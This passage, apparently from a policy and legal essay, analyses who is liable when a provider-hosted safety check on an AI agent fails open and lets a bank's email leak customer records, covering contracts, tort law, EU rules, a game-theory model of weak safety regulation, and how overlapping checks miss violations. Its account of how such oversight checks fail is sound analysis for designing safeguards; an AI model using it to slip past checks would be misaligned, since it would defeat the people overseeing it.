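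Court review requires a clear legal standard, and the June order provides none. It creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government, and the NSA's test is secret. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor went to court quickly and carried the burden of proving that a film was not protected by the First Amendment. It is not yet settled whether AI models count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system for model weights should have First Amendment protections whether or not models count as speech.

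Publishing orders is the easiest of these safeguards to provide. The public could read the Commerce letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later. Officials have a legitimate reason to keep the details of a dangerous technique secret, but they can still publish who must do what, under which law and until when. Tillipman proposes a similar division for testing, with a public standard and a confidential annex on threats.

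Publication matters even more for orders that affect only some requests. When Fable 5 disappeared, everyone noticed within hours. If a government secretly told a provider to block certain questions, or questions from certain people, each user would see only a refusal, and the bank might blame its own rules or its vendor. There seems to be no public evidence that the US government has given a model provider such an order, but customers would have trouble detecting one. A law that lets officials restrict models should therefore also make them report how many orders they issue and how many people each one affects.

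## Who is liable when a check fails?

A user who can't tell whose rule blocked her message has a reason to complain, but she has usually lost little. A check that fails to block something can do much more harm. Suppose the bank's agent has drafted its reply about the overdraft fee with forty customers' records pasted in, and Anthropic's servers are holding the email until the security vendor's server responds. That server is overloaded and returns "deny" after six seconds, when the limit is five. The bank never changed the default setting, which is to fail open, meaning that the email is sent if no response arrives in time. The email has therefore already gone out.

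The customer who complained now has the records of thirty-nine strangers. A week later a thief breaks into her mailbox, finds the records, phones one of the thirty-nine, pretends to be the bank and talks him into transferring $9,000. The bank spends another $60,000 on lawyers, notices to customers and credit monitoring. (The amounts are invented.)

Four companies had a part in this:

| Company | What it promised | What it controlled | What it knew |
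|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | To protect its customers' data | The database query, the agent's permissions and the failure setting | That unchecked requests would go through, if anyone read the settings |
| Anthropic | A service "as is" | The model, the checkpoint and the default setting | That no verdict had arrived in time |
| The security vendor | To judge what Anthropic sent | The server's speed and its tests | That the email broke the rule, one second too late |
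| Microsoft, which runs the email system | To deliver mail from authorized accounts | The mail system and its filters | Who sent the email, who received it and what it contained |

The bank can't easily argue that the default surprised it, because when an administrator turns enforcement on, Anthropic displays a confirmation that repeats the bank's choice of failing open or closed.

### What the contracts leave with the bank

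Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic doesn't promise that its services will be free of errors or interruptions. A large bank will probably negotiate its own contract, starting from these standard terms.

The terms bar the bank from recovering indirect losses, such as lost business and damage to its reputation, and cap its recovery of all other losses at the fees it paid in the previous twelve months. If the bank pays Anthropic $2 million a year, a $69,000 leak falls well below the cap, and the two sides would argue about whether credit monitoring and lawyers' bills are direct losses. If the agent had leaked forty thousand records at a cost of $8 million, the bank would bear at least $6 million.

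The indemnities (promises to cover the other side's legal bills and damages) are even more one-sided. Anthropic will defend the bank against claims that Claude's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, which doesn't help the bank here. The bank must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the bank provided. If the thirty-nine customers sued Anthropic, the bank might have to pay its own lawyers and Anthropic's. The twelve-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

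The terms make exceptions for fraud, deliberate misconduct, violations of law and breaches of the contract. They don't list negligence, but California law governs these terms outside Europe, and California courts usually interpret a general indemnity as not covering a company's own active negligence. California also doesn't let a contract excuse a company from liability for deliberate harm, but a timeout that Anthropic handled exactly as its manual describes is far from deliberate harm.

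The date of the leak matters too. An undated archived copy of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limits the company's liability for beta products to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Inference hooks were in beta from August until 5 November. If those terms were in force, a bank that had the same leak in October could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic.

OpenAI's business terms are similar, with a few important differences. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would materially match their documentation, which gives a customer grounds to sue if a documented check doesn't work. The agreement capped damages at twelve months' fees, except in cases such as gross negligence, and excluded all liability for beta services. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to contracts, shows that the terms still excluded liability for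 indirect losses in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers who use agents "responsible for actions they take and content they share" and require customers to supervise the agents in a way that suits the task. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for data after it reaches another company's application. If the bank's agent ran on ChatGPT, OpenAI could cite both clauses.

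Security vendors usually promise less in their contracts than in their advertising. Palo Alto Networks markets its connection to Claude under the heading "Deploy Claude Without the Risk", which a court would probably treat as a slogan. Vendors commonly cap their liability at a multiple of the customer's fees and don't promise to catch every leak. They may guarantee that the server will be available for a certain share of the month, but the usual compensation for missing that target is a discount on the next bill.

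A much larger dispute over liability caps began in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta go ahead with most of its claims, including gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap. The case for gross negligence is much weaker when an overloaded server answers one second late, unless the vendor had known about the problem for months.

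Microsoft is the hardest of the four to blame. Its mail system received an ordinary message from an authorized account and delivered it. The bank could have bought or written a filter for that system. If it had paid Microsoft for one that failed, Microsoft's position would look much more like the vendor's.

These disputes may rarely reach a public court, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require customers to use arbitration. That makes it hard to learn how these clauses work in practice.

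### What the bank's customers can claim

The thirty-nine customers never agreed to any of those limits. The bank is the obvious party for them to seek compensation from, and the law on its responsibility is fairly settled. US bank regulators said in joint guidance in 2023 that hiring an outside company doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. If the thief had moved the $9,000 himself, federal rules on electronic payments would normally require the bank to refund it. But those rules generally don't cover a transfer that the customer was tricked into making, so this customer may have to prove that the bank was negligent.

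American judges often think about negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm times its size:

*B* < *P* × *L*

In the earlier bank example, one request in a thousand broke the rule. If blocking a harmless request wastes $5 of somebody's time, failing closed costs about $5,000 for each violation it stops. Failing open is reasonable if the average violation does less harm than that. Many violations do no harm, so the bank has a decent defence of its failure setting. Its defence for not limiting each database query to a single customer is much weaker, because an engineer might have added that limit in a few days.

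Whether the customer can also sue the vendor or Anthropic is uncertain. The best-known rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that many courts follow. It covers a company that agrees to provide a service to someone and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If the company does the job carelessly, it can be liable to that person in any of three situations:

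- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because somebody relied on the service.

The vendor fits this description quite well. The bank has a duty to protect its customers' data and has paid the vendor to perform part of that duty. If the bank also switched off an older mail filter because it trusted the new check, it relied on the vendor's service and its customers became less safe. Anthropic fits less well because it undertook to carry out verdicts and follow the bank's settings, and it did both.

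But section 324A covers only physical harm, so it doesn't cover a man who loses $9,000 over the phone. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, though there are exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer over stolen personal data because it had collected the data and stored it carelessly. That ruling helps the thirty-nine much more against the bank than against a vendor they have never heard of.

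The rule would matter more if a hospital's agent sent a patient the wrong dose after a failed check. Courts have applied the same principle to safety inspections. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a building site where a hoist later fell and killed workers. Some states then passed laws to protect insurers from such suits, partly because insurers might otherwise stop inspecting. No court appears to have applied section 324A to a provider-hosted checkpoint, so we can only infer from older cases how one would rule.

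### Is the vendor the bank's agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* offers another theory for holding a software company liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

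The judge distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that mechanically applies the employer's criteria. A security server that uses a classifier to decide which emails are dangerous is closer to Workday's software. Anthropic's checkpoint carries out "allow" or "deny" without evaluating the email, so it is more like a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in.

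But *Mobley* probably wouldn't help after the leak, because the discrimination laws in that case define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and data protection law in the United States has no general equivalent. The case would be more relevant if the vendor's server kept blocking older job-seekers' applications from reaching the bank's recruiting agent. The *Mobley* rulings were also early ones about whether the claims could go ahead, and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

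### Is a broken check a defective product?

A person injured by a defective product can often sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods and disagreed about whether it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. The judge allowed the claims only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. A default that lets unchecked emails through is also a design choice, but a bank that could have changed it with one click would be a much less sympathetic plaintiff than the mother.

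The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems and software that runs on the supplier's servers. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Companies can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, and courts can order them to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

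Manufacturers used to have a good defence if a defect appeared only after the product left their control. Under the directive, they remain liable for defects caused by software updates they control, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Anthropic can change its checkpoint at any time, so it would find this defence hard to use.

It is less clear whether Anthropic would be liable for the vendor's server. A manufacturer can be liable for a connected service that it supplies or approves. But according to the directive's preamble, making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as approval. When Anthropic launched inference hooks, it named four vendors and left the choice to the customer, which looks like a recommendation rather than approval.

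None of this is likely to matter for the bank's leak. The directive compensates people, but not businesses, for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A family might have a claim, for example, if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs. The directive doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses by themselves, so the thirty-nine people whose records went to a stranger would have no claim unless they became ill as a result.

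If the bank were European, they would do better under GDPR, which allows compensation for financial losses and distress. Any company responsible for part of the damage may have to pay the whole amount, and can then recover the others' shares. A supplier that handles data on the bank's behalf is liable only if it broke its own duties under GDPR or went against the bank's instructions. Anthropic could argue that failing open was the bank's instruction. That defence seems strong but is untested. The AI Act adds duties for both companies but no right to compensation.

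### The more a provider inspects, the more it knows

Anthropic's defence also depends on how little it knew. Its hook system detected that a verdict was missing but did not scan the email for other people's records. If Anthropic had run its own leak detector and ignored an alarm, the customers could argue that it knew about the danger and did nothing.

Anthropic examines some conversations for misuse. For models it designates "Covered Models", the archived terms let it keep customers' data and review it for safety, even if a customer has a zero data retention agreement. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would keep less data but look for the same kinds of misuse. A provider that finds signs of a planned attack is in a difficult position. OpenAI had suspended the Tumbler Ridge user's account about eight months before the shooting, so nobody needs to prove that it could have noticed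 the user.

California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist who learns of a patient's threat against someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient, and extending it to a company with hundreds of millions of users would be a big step. But a court might do so, and because of that risk a provider's lawyers might reasonably advise it to monitor users less, which would be bad for everyone who benefits from the monitoring.

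Congress tried to solve this problem for websites in 1996, after the *Prodigy* ruling held a company liable because it screened users' posts. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, online services generally aren't liable for what other people post, and they aren't liable for good-faith blocking of material they find objectionable. The law also protects companies that supply blocking tools. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied that provision to protect Kaspersky, a security company, after its software blocked another firm's programs.

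A security vendor therefore has some protection in the United States if its server blocks too much, but that provision doesn't protect it if the server misses a leak. The protection for other people's content doesn't fit well either. A company loses it for content it helps create, and although the records came from the bank, Claude wrote the email. Whether Section 230 covers a model's output is unsettled, but most arguments are against coverage, including statements by the two legislators who wrote the law.

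Promises can also create liability that Section 230 doesn't remove. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a man posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee told her the company would take the profiles down, but it didn't. The appeals court rejected her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service it had taken on, which is close to a section 324A claim. But it let her argue that Yahoo had broken a promise she relied on. A provider may therefore face more legal risk if it announces a safety check than if it runs one quietly.

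The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content until they know about it. A host doesn't lose that protection just because it voluntarily searches for such content, but it has to act quickly once it finds any. The protection applies to companies that store information provided by users, so it is doubtful whether it covers an email written by a company's own model.

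American legal protection for voluntary screening may shrink. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a discussion draft, released by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026, that would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. If nothing replaced that protection, some services would again face less legal risk by not screening.

### Lawsuits and bills that could move the cost

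A state attorney general can sue under consumer protection law by arguing that a company misled people about what its product did. The state then doesn't have to show that the company owed outsiders a duty to check anything. A vendor that promised a bank it would catch "every" leak could face the same argument. A win might not compensate the man who lost $9,000, because penalties usually go to the state.

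Several proposals in Congress would give outsiders a more direct claim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which gets the most attention, as a discussion draft. One clause of the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties but not private lawsuits.

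Whether the clause covers the bank's email would depend on its final wording. The employee intended the agent to reply but not to attach forty records, so in ordinary English the action was unintended. But Claude followed a sloppy instruction using a badly designed query, and Anthropic would say the bank caused the mistake.

A separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, also wrote the FRONTIER Act.

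The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. It would also bar developers from imposing contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. If a developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, a deployer might have to pay in its place. Otherwise, the deployer could recover the developer's share. That could be worth more to the bank than anything in Anthropic's current terms.

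None of these proposals is law. Campaigners are also offering model bills to the states. One from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they were careful, and would void contracts that make others cover the cost. It exempts deployers and companies that supply tools, and a leak of forty records would be too small for it to cover. Another of the institute's bills would treat the most advanced models as products and let an injured person recover the full amount from any liable company in the chain. That would help a victim who can't tell whether the provider, the vendor or the bank made the decisive mistake.

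### Failing closed, or having no check

If the bank had chosen to fail closed, the same six-second answer would have stopped the email. The employee would have seen an error, tried again and perhaps received the vendor's denial. The bank would have lost a few minutes of work and could hardly have recovered that loss from anyone, because the standard terms don't promise uninterrupted service. Blocking an urgent fraud warning could do more harm, and the bank would probably still be the main target of any claim, because it chose a setting that stops good messages along with bad ones.

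If the email had gone out despite that setting, Anthropic would be in a much worse legal position. It would have ignored a documented instruction from its customer, and the bank could argue that this breached the contract, which might also release the bank from the indemnity. Anthropic would also lose its best defence under GDPR. The fee cap would probably still apply to the bank's own claim.

Anthropic explained in the beta version of its configuration guide that it uses real requests to test whether a failed security server has recovered, and that each of these requests goes ahead even if the server doesn't answer. A bank that had chosen to block requests whenever its security server failed could therefore still have leaked an email during a test, and Anthropic could have replied that it had disclosed this in the guide.

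A wrong verdict shifts blame toward the vendor. If the vendor's server had answered "allow" in half a second, the failure setting would be irrelevant, and the bank would ask why a product sold to catch customer data missed forty records. The bank would still have to overcome the vendor's contractual protections, and the thirty-nine customers would still sue the bank first.

If there were no provider check, there would be no vendor to hold liable, and Anthropic would answer only for the model's mistake, which its terms mostly assign to its customer, the bank. The bank would therefore bear nearly the whole cost. Its own customers might also argue that it was careless not to buy a check. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs didn't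 carry them. Inference hooks are only four months old, so that argument is weak today, but it will get stronger if such checks become cheap, reliable and common.

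## Do provider checks make deployers more or less accountable?

A court can order the bank to pay for the leak even if nobody at the bank can explain why the email went out. Customers whose records an AI agent can read would probably want more than that. Accountability for an action can be broken into three tests:

1. Somebody identifiable decided that the action could go ahead.
2. A record shows what they decided and why.
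3. That person or organization answers for the result, by explaining it, putting it right or paying for it.

An organization can pass one test and fail the others. The bank might keep complete logs of an agent that nobody is in charge of, or an executive might be in charge of the agent but unable to find out what it did.

### The bank with and without a checkpoint

Without a checkpoint, the bank answers for the leak but does badly on the other two tests. The employee told the agent to deal with a complaint, and the agent chose what to put in the reply. Somebody had given the agent access to email and the customer database, but nobody decided that forty people's records could leave the bank. The stored conversation and the mail log record what the agent did, but not why anyone allowed it.

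A checkpoint helps make deployers accountable. At a bank, for example, somebody has to write the rule about other customers' data, and Anthropic lets only the bank's account owners configure the check, so the bank can find out who chose the settings. If the security server stops an email, it can return a reason.

The record contains much less when the server wrongly allows something. An "allow" verdict doesn't need a reason, and Anthropic's hook system stores only basic details such as the verdict and the time. After a leak, the bank can therefore prove that the server approved the email at 2:14 p.m., but it can't explain why unless the vendor kept its own notes.

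These checks can also make it harder to tell who made a decision. The vendor's software judged the email using a test that the bank's compliance staff may never have read. The employee may have assumed that any message that passed was fine, while the compliance staff may have assumed that the employee was reading the drafts. The bank is still responsible for the result, but it can now blame two other companies.

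### Who should have the final say?

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that providers should limit what models can do, while the deployer should have the final say over each important action. Wang defines final authority as the right to approve, delay or refuse an action, and to justify that decision later.

Providers would still test their models for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release them. But even a provider that understands its model perfectly doesn't know whether the person receiving a file is an approved contact. Wang gives ordinary examples, such as an agent that sends documents to an outside law firm, changes a payment system or gives somebody temporary access to one. The organization using the agent knows who may approve these actions and what happens if they go wrong. Wang describes the risk of leaving these decisions to the provider as "authority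 without consequence".

Wang compares the two arrangements on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Provider has final authority | Deployer has final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they tell apart actions that look alike but mean different things? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement work across different companies' systems? | Weak | Strong |
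| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that survives later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they notice dangerous abilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer wins on five of the six criteria, but this is less decisive than it looks, because Wang chose the criteria, rated both sides and didn't weight the criteria. Someone who worries mostly about AI-assisted bioweapons could accept every rating in the table and still want the provider to have the final say.

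Wang also argues that governments already lean towards deployers, based on his reading of five jurisdictions:

- The European Union is mixed but leans towards providers. They have direct duties under the AI Act and must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but deployers organize that oversight themselves.
- The United States leans strongly towards deployers. NIST's voluntary framework asks each organization to manage risks according to its own needs and tolerance for risk.
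- Singapore also leans strongly towards deployers. Its 2026 framework for AI agents keeps humans accountable and expects organizations to control the agents they use.
- Japan leans towards deployers, since its guidelines address businesses that use AI and encourage them to take precautions voluntarily.
- Canada is in the middle. Its voluntary code covers both developers and managers of AI systems, and a 2025 guide gives the managers more detailed advice.

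This is decent evidence that governments expect deployers to do a lot of the work. It is weaker evidence about who has final authority, because a guide for businesses that use AI will naturally focus on what those businesses should do. All of the five examples except the EU also rest mainly on voluntary guidance.

Wang has an interest in the answer, because he works for Ond Holdings, a company in Toronto, and uses the paper to promote his own record-keeping design, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. The design would attach a record to each important action and add to that record at five points: when the organization checks whether the action is permissible, when the action begins, when the system notes its assumptions, when somebody approves the action, and when the outcome is known. Wang admits that being close to this design may have biased the comparison. But the design does address a gap in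 the bank's records, because it would keep the reasons for approving an action as well as for refusing one.

Wang published the paper in June 2026, two months before Anthropic launched inference hooks. The hooks fit his argument fairly well, because the bank's own server judges each proposed action. They do worse on portability, since an Anthropic hook can't check an agent that runs on another company's model. They also don't quite give the bank the final say, because Anthropic's usage policy still applies and either company can block an action.

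### The case for the provider

The best argument for giving providers more authority is that deployers often don't bear the consequences of what their agents do. When thirty-nine customers' records went to a stranger, much of the harm fell on those customers. A company that uses an agent to run a scam suffers almost no consequences unless it is caught, and asking it to approve the agent's emails doesn't protect the people it is scamming.

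Providers also know things that deployers can't. For example, they may discover during testing that a model behaves badly in very long conversations. And leaving everything to deployers would produce very uneven protection, because a large bank may have a whole department for AI risk while a ten-person company has nobody.

Wang concedes much of this. He would let providers set minimum standards and accepts that they may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic uses. If an action raises both kinds of concern, he wants both sides to approve it. On uneven protection, he replies that even a consistent rule from the provider can't determine whether a bank's transfer followed the bank's own approval process.

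That seems right for the bank's data rules, but it leaves out crimes such as ordinary fraud. A fake invoice isn't a catastrophe, so it wouldn't trigger an emergency veto, and the deployer may be the one committing the crime. A provider that wants to stop fraud has to be able to refuse some ordinary business actions, even when the deployer has approved them.

### A model of two companies and a regulator

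Dividing the work this way assumes that both companies will do their share. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to examine what happens when one company can leave the work to the other. Their model has a developer, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular market such as medical notes. They act in this order:

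1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's product or both.
2. The developer decides how safe to make its model.
3. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two companies share the revenue.

Either company can quit if it would lose money, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that affects revenue. The developer brings safety to a level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Revenue is *r* × β₁, of which the developer gets a share δ. The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The profits are:

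Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms make each additional bit of safety cost more than the last, so a company adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

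Now the regulator requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.49, a floor that Laufer and colleagues use in their proof. (They let the companies renegotiate the revenue split, but it stays even here to simplify the arithmetic.) The product is already safer than that, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.49 because the developer can now add nothing. The specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it still earns a tiny profit of 0.0049 if it stays. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 because it gets half the revenue and spends nothing.

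That is a small drop, but a lower floor can cause a much larger one. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A floor of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer contributes as before, because it would lose too much revenue by doing nothing.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
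|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Final product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product safer (fourth row). But the specialist does most of the work and earns nothing, because the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from quitting.

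The last row is the most encouraging result, also from an example in the paper. When the regulator sets a floor for each company, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did with no rule. They can't get there through a voluntary agreement because the specialist moves last. If the developer kept its promise and added 0.50, the specialist could break its own promise, add only 0.25 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute the extra safety unless a rule binds the specialist too.

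In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in a broader set of cases, where the companies also invest in performance. A floor backfires only if it is at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. This can happen when the regulator sets floors for both companies, but not when it sets one only for the developer.

### Does the model apply to checkpoints?

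The model doesn't include a checkpoint, so applying it to inference hooks is an extrapolation. Laufer says in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model also doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. He compares the problem to a rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own quality controls.

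In the bank example, a regulator might order banks to check their agents for prompt injection but set a low standard that most already meet. Anthropic would then have less reason to train Claude to resist hidden instructions, because it would expect the banks' servers to catch them.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be this strong. Anthropic sells the same models to many customers, most of whom are not banks, so it would be strange to weaken Claude for everyone because of a banking rule. Anthropic might also lose customers to rivals if Claude were easy to trick. The model in Laufer and colleagues' paper has only one developer, and they leave competition for future research.

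The model is too optimistic in treating safety as a single number, which lets the specialist make up for anything the developer leaves out. A specialist such as a bank can't retrain Claude. It can only try to catch the bad actions that result, some of which will look normal.

The opposite worry is that the bank will relax when the provider does more. In this example, the equations have the specialist adding 0.25 when there is no rule, however much the developer contributes. But a specialist doing only enough to reach a legal minimum can reduce its own safety work by as much as the developer adds. This suggests that a bank trying mainly to satisfy its examiners is more likely to relax than one that wants to prevent leaks for its own reasons.

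### How much can a bank relax?

Suppose the bank already has a filter in its mail system that catches 80% of the emails that break its rule and misses 20%. It then turns on a check at the provider that catches 70%. If the two checks make mistakes independently, a bad email gets past both only 6% of the time:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

The bank's own filter can get much worse before the bank loses this benefit. If the filter catches a share *d* of violations, the two checks together miss (1 − *d*) × 0.30, which exceeds the original 20% only if *d* falls below one third. If the filter declined from catching 80% of violations to 60%, the two checks together would still miss only 12%.

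So relaxing somewhat isn't necessarily a bad decision. If the bank was content to miss 20%, it might reasonably move some staff from the mail filter to another problem. It is more worrying if nobody makes that decision and the filter gets worse because everyone assumes the other check is working.

The bank's statistics could make this more likely. The filter used to stop 80 of every 100 bad emails. Once the provider's check stops 70 before they reach the mail system, the filter receives only 30 and stops 24. A manager who sees the number of blocked emails fall from 80 to 24 may conclude that the filter is no longer worth paying for, although it still stops 80% of the bad emails it receives.

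The benefit shrinks if both checks miss the same emails. This could easily happen if, for instance, the bank buys both from one vendor or neither can read an account number in a screenshot. In the worst case, every email that gets past the more accurate check also gets past the other.

| Bank's own filter catches | Missed if the checks are independent | Missed if their mistakes overlap as much as possible |
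|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 6% | 20% |
| 60% | 12% | 30% |
| 33% | 20% | 30% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% |

If the overlap is as large as possible, the second check adds nothing while the filter works well, and if the bank relaxes at all, it ends up worse off than before it bought the check.

A bank can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by running the same 200 fake violations through each check separately. If the bank's filter misses 40 of them, a second check that catches 70% of violations should catch about 28 of those 40, provided its misses are unrelated to the filter's. If it catches only 10, the two checks together miss 15% of violations rather than 6%. The bank would then gain more from a different kind of check, such as one that compares each account number with the recipient's, than from another scanner of the same type.

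### Do deployers actually relax?

There seems to be no public study of whether companies weaken their own controls after a provider adds a check, which is unsurprising because inference hooks launched only four months ago. Existing surveys and reviews describe how well deployers were managing AI before then, which at least indicates how much control there was to weaken.

The most useful evidence comes from APRA, which regulates Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of the largest ones. APRA (2026) told the industry in a letter that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not examine the main risks closely enough. Many boards were still learning what they needed to know about AI to challenge what people told them. Internal audit and risk teams often lacked the skills to assess AI, especially agents. Many companies relied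 mainly on written policies, or on finding problems afterwards, to keep staff from using AI tools outside the approved rules.

These findings are consistent with companies trusting their suppliers too much, but they don't show that the suppliers' checks caused it. Before AI, the boards may have known just as little about the software they bought.

British financial firms seem to be better at naming someone responsible for AI than at understanding the AI they use. Tech Monitor reports that 84% of firms had an accountable person or team for AI, while 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Understanding was worst at firms that relied on other companies' systems. The figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. They are now two years old, and the Bank announced another round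 for 2026 in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

Other surveys suggest that people are accountable for systems they don't control. IBM found that this was true of two-thirds of the technology executives it surveyed, according to Wang. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said their organization had a mature way of governing AI agents.

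Many deployers may have had few checks of their own to relax. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that only 23% of organizations said they enforced AI security at the moment an agent acts. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and on employees following them, and 11% had nothing in place. Although 40% had agents that could write to email systems, 91% of organizations found out what an agent had done only afterwards. The report is published on the website of Netskope, one of the four vendors that Anthropic named when it launched inference hooks, and Netskope benefits if companies think their security is poor. But APRA, which has no products to sell, found similar weaknesses in its review.

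If these figures are roughly right, a provider's check would be the first real-time check that most deployers have had. Those deployers have no mail filter of their own to weaken, so the check should make leaks less common. Large banks that already have good controls are at greater risk of relaxing them. But a company that has only the provider's check may never learn to tell whether it works.

A proper study would follow similar companies that did and didn't turn on a provider's check. It would test each company's own controls before and after with the same planted violations, and count the staff who work on those controls. Regulators such as APRA could probably do this most easily, because they can already demand the information.

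### What the contract should include

Whether a checkpoint makes the bank more accountable depends a lot on what else the bank does. APRA found little evidence of contracts with specific terms on audits, model changes, incidents or changes in how suppliers handle data. Some companies also depended heavily on one provider, and few had tested how they would replace it.

In response, the law firm MinterEllison recommends in *APRA's AI letter* (2026) that contracts require suppliers to give notice when they change a model or their handling of data, and define which incidents suppliers must report. It also recommends giving customers the right to inspect the supplier and to take their data and settings with them if they leave. The firm adds that customers have to monitor and enforce these terms. A bank gains very little from a right to audit a supplier if it employs nobody who could carry out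 the audit.

For a checkpoint, the most useful of these is probably the duty to report incidents. The contract could require Anthropic to tell the bank within a day if a fault causes it to skip checks, and the vendor to say when it changes the test behind a verdict. A large bank might get both promises, but a small company will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, which is a good reason for regulators to put some duties on providers directly.

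### What to record and who should read it

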